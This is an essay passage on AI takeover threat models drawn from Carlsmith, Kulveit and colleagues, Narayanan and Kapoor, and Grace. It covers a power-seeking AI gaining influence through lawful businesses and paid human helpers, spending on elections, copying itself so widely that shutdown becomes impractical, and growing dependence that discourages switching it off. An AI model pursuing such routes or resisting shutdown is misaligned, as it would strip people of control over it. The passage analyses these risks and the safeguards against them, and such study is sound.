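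None of the usual reasons for reversing a transaction applies here. The customers meant to pay and received their goods, so there is no fraud for a bank to investigate. The prices were normal, and nobody has a better claim to the money. A government could pass a law to confiscate it, but that would punish an owner who had done nothing illegal, and other owners of AI-run businesses would probably object.

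Carlsmith points out that an AI seeking power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. People might see nothing hostile until the AI had a lot of influence, because every sale would look legitimate. The same is true of an AI that works through human partners, who may believe they are running an ordinary company.

A lawful business leaves records that help people intervene later. Companies file accounts, pay taxes and hold bank accounts in somebody's name. If people discovered that one AI was steering a hundred companies towards its own ends, courts could freeze the companies' bank accounts. Similar records helped the trustee who recovered money for Bernard Madoff's victims, but his case rested on fraud, and a court might find no fraud in a hundred honest businesses.

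### Money already spent

Once the AI has spent the money, the people who received it have claims of their own, like an honest dealer who sells a van to a thief paying with stolen money. Someone who has worked for an AI for a month in good faith would have a strong case for keeping her wages, and taking them back wouldn't undo the work.

An AI's control of hardware is much easier to undo than its influence. Police can seize a server, or the electricity supplier can cut its power, as long as somebody knows where it is. Suppose instead that an AI spends $10 million on advertisements for a candidate who narrowly wins an election. A court may fine the campaign, but the winner will probably stay in office, and any laws she helps pass will remain in force until the legislature repeals them.

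Once an AI has spent its money, its power no longer depends on an entry in a ledger, so voiding entries works only if people act before then. If a thief sells stablecoins for ether before a freeze, investigators can still watch the ether, but if an AI spends the money on persuading people, those people may be all that is left to trace.

The AI's need for human help gives people another chance to stop it. A contractor who learned that an AI was paying might refuse to build a data centre, or an employee might go to the police. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That limit would make it harder for the AI to get workers to take serious risks, but it would matter much less if the AI offered good wages for ordinary work, because accepting the job would be in the workers' interests.

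The protection also weakens as machines replace workers. Carlsmith thinks an AI could control automated factories, laboratories and vehicles much more easily than ones that need people. If an AI can get a factory to build more computers without employing anyone, it has fewer people to pay and fewer who might refuse to help.

### Authority that people hand over

People may also give AI power because it does useful work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence this way even if AI systems never stole anything or planned a takeover.

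Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but companies and states also need people. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States rely on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. They compare a state funded by AI with one that lives on oil revenue, whose rulers can keep the elite and the army loyal without depending as much on everyone else.

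Competition could gradually remove the need for people. Suppose one insurer has an employee check every claim decision, while a rival lets an AI decide and charges less. The first insurer may have to copy its rival or lose its customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face similar pressure, since a state that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't.

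They also doubt that noticing the problem would be enough to stop it, because people would have to act through institutions under the same pressure. A government might tax AI companies and give everyone an income. That would help people who had lost their jobs, but it would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of their profits influencing the government.

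Record-keepers can't do much about this kind of gain, because there is no mistaken or fraudulent transfer to reverse. A minister has the formal authority to stop following an AI's advice at any time, but she may no longer have officials who can do the work, since people have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible".

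Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if a company has people approve every AI decision, either those people will approve decisions without properly checking them or the company will lose to a less careful competitor. But they think auditing, monitoring and technical limits can keep people in control without requiring them to approve every decision. They also expect companies to want this control, because an AI that makes too many mistakes is bad for business. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the speed, scale and complexity of AI labour will make it too hard for people to oversee closely.

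The disagreement matters most when the AI works well by the company's own standards. An insurer will quickly replace an AI that loses money, but it has less reason to replace one that profitably rejects valid claims from customers who are unlikely to sue. Regulators could step in, but only if they still understood the system and didn't depend on it themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor take concentrated power and democratic decline seriously, though they think such risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

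*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or an early disaster led governments to restrict AI, people might keep enough control to change course. Kulveit and colleagues also describe pressures they expect to grow, but don't show that people have already lost much influence. They report that labour's share of American GDP has been remarkably stable for over a century.

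Even so, a stable share may not be very reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before full automation. They suggest also watching other measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount those systems spend without supervision. These could reveal a loss of control while people still have jobs and savings to bargain with.

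### When people depend on what they would switch off

Dependence on an AI can also weaken the response to an open attack. Suppose a bank suspects that the AI running its payments is diverting money. The bank might lose $1 billion if it leaves the AI on, but switching it off would cost $5 million a day for the 30 days staff need to take over, or $150 million in total.

If switching off the AI would prevent the whole loss, it is worth doing once the chance of that loss exceeds 15%. If staff could take over in ten days, the threshold would be only 5%. But if customers and other banks would bear $700 million of the loss, a bank that cared only about its own $300 million would wait until the chance exceeded 50% instead of 15%. Carlsmith similarly notes that a company can profit from releasing an AI while others bear most of the risk.

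Institutions may also protect the firms they serve. If the London Metal Exchange's members had depended on the cancelled nickel trades to survive, the exchange's fear of defaults would have been a reason to let the trades stand.

Carlsmith's most extreme example is an AI with so many backup copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. People might decide to share power with it instead. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and he questions whether the arrangement could last, because the AI might keep trying to gain more power.

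Still, a large and visible attack could make people willing to make sacrifices they had previously refused. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a significant decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. He thinks a frightening enough AI failure could lead to worldwide bans on some automated systems. A theft from millions of bank customers might prompt such bans, but people would probably not ban a payment system that had worked well for five years, even if its staff no longer knew how to work without it.

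Grace compares AI systems with corporations, which are powerful and pursue goals that often conflict with the public interest. People depend on corporations too, but can generally control the problems they cause. She mentions that this may be because corporations are made of people. Employees can refuse orders or give evidence in court, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of restraint.

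A bank could preserve its ability to switch off the AI by training staff to run essential payments without it and holding regular drills. This would cost money every year, so a competitor that skipped the drills could charge less. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring drills at every bank. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies in meatpacking, mining and aviation once competed by neglecting safety, and argue that this kind of competition ends when regulation makes companies bear the cost of that neglect.
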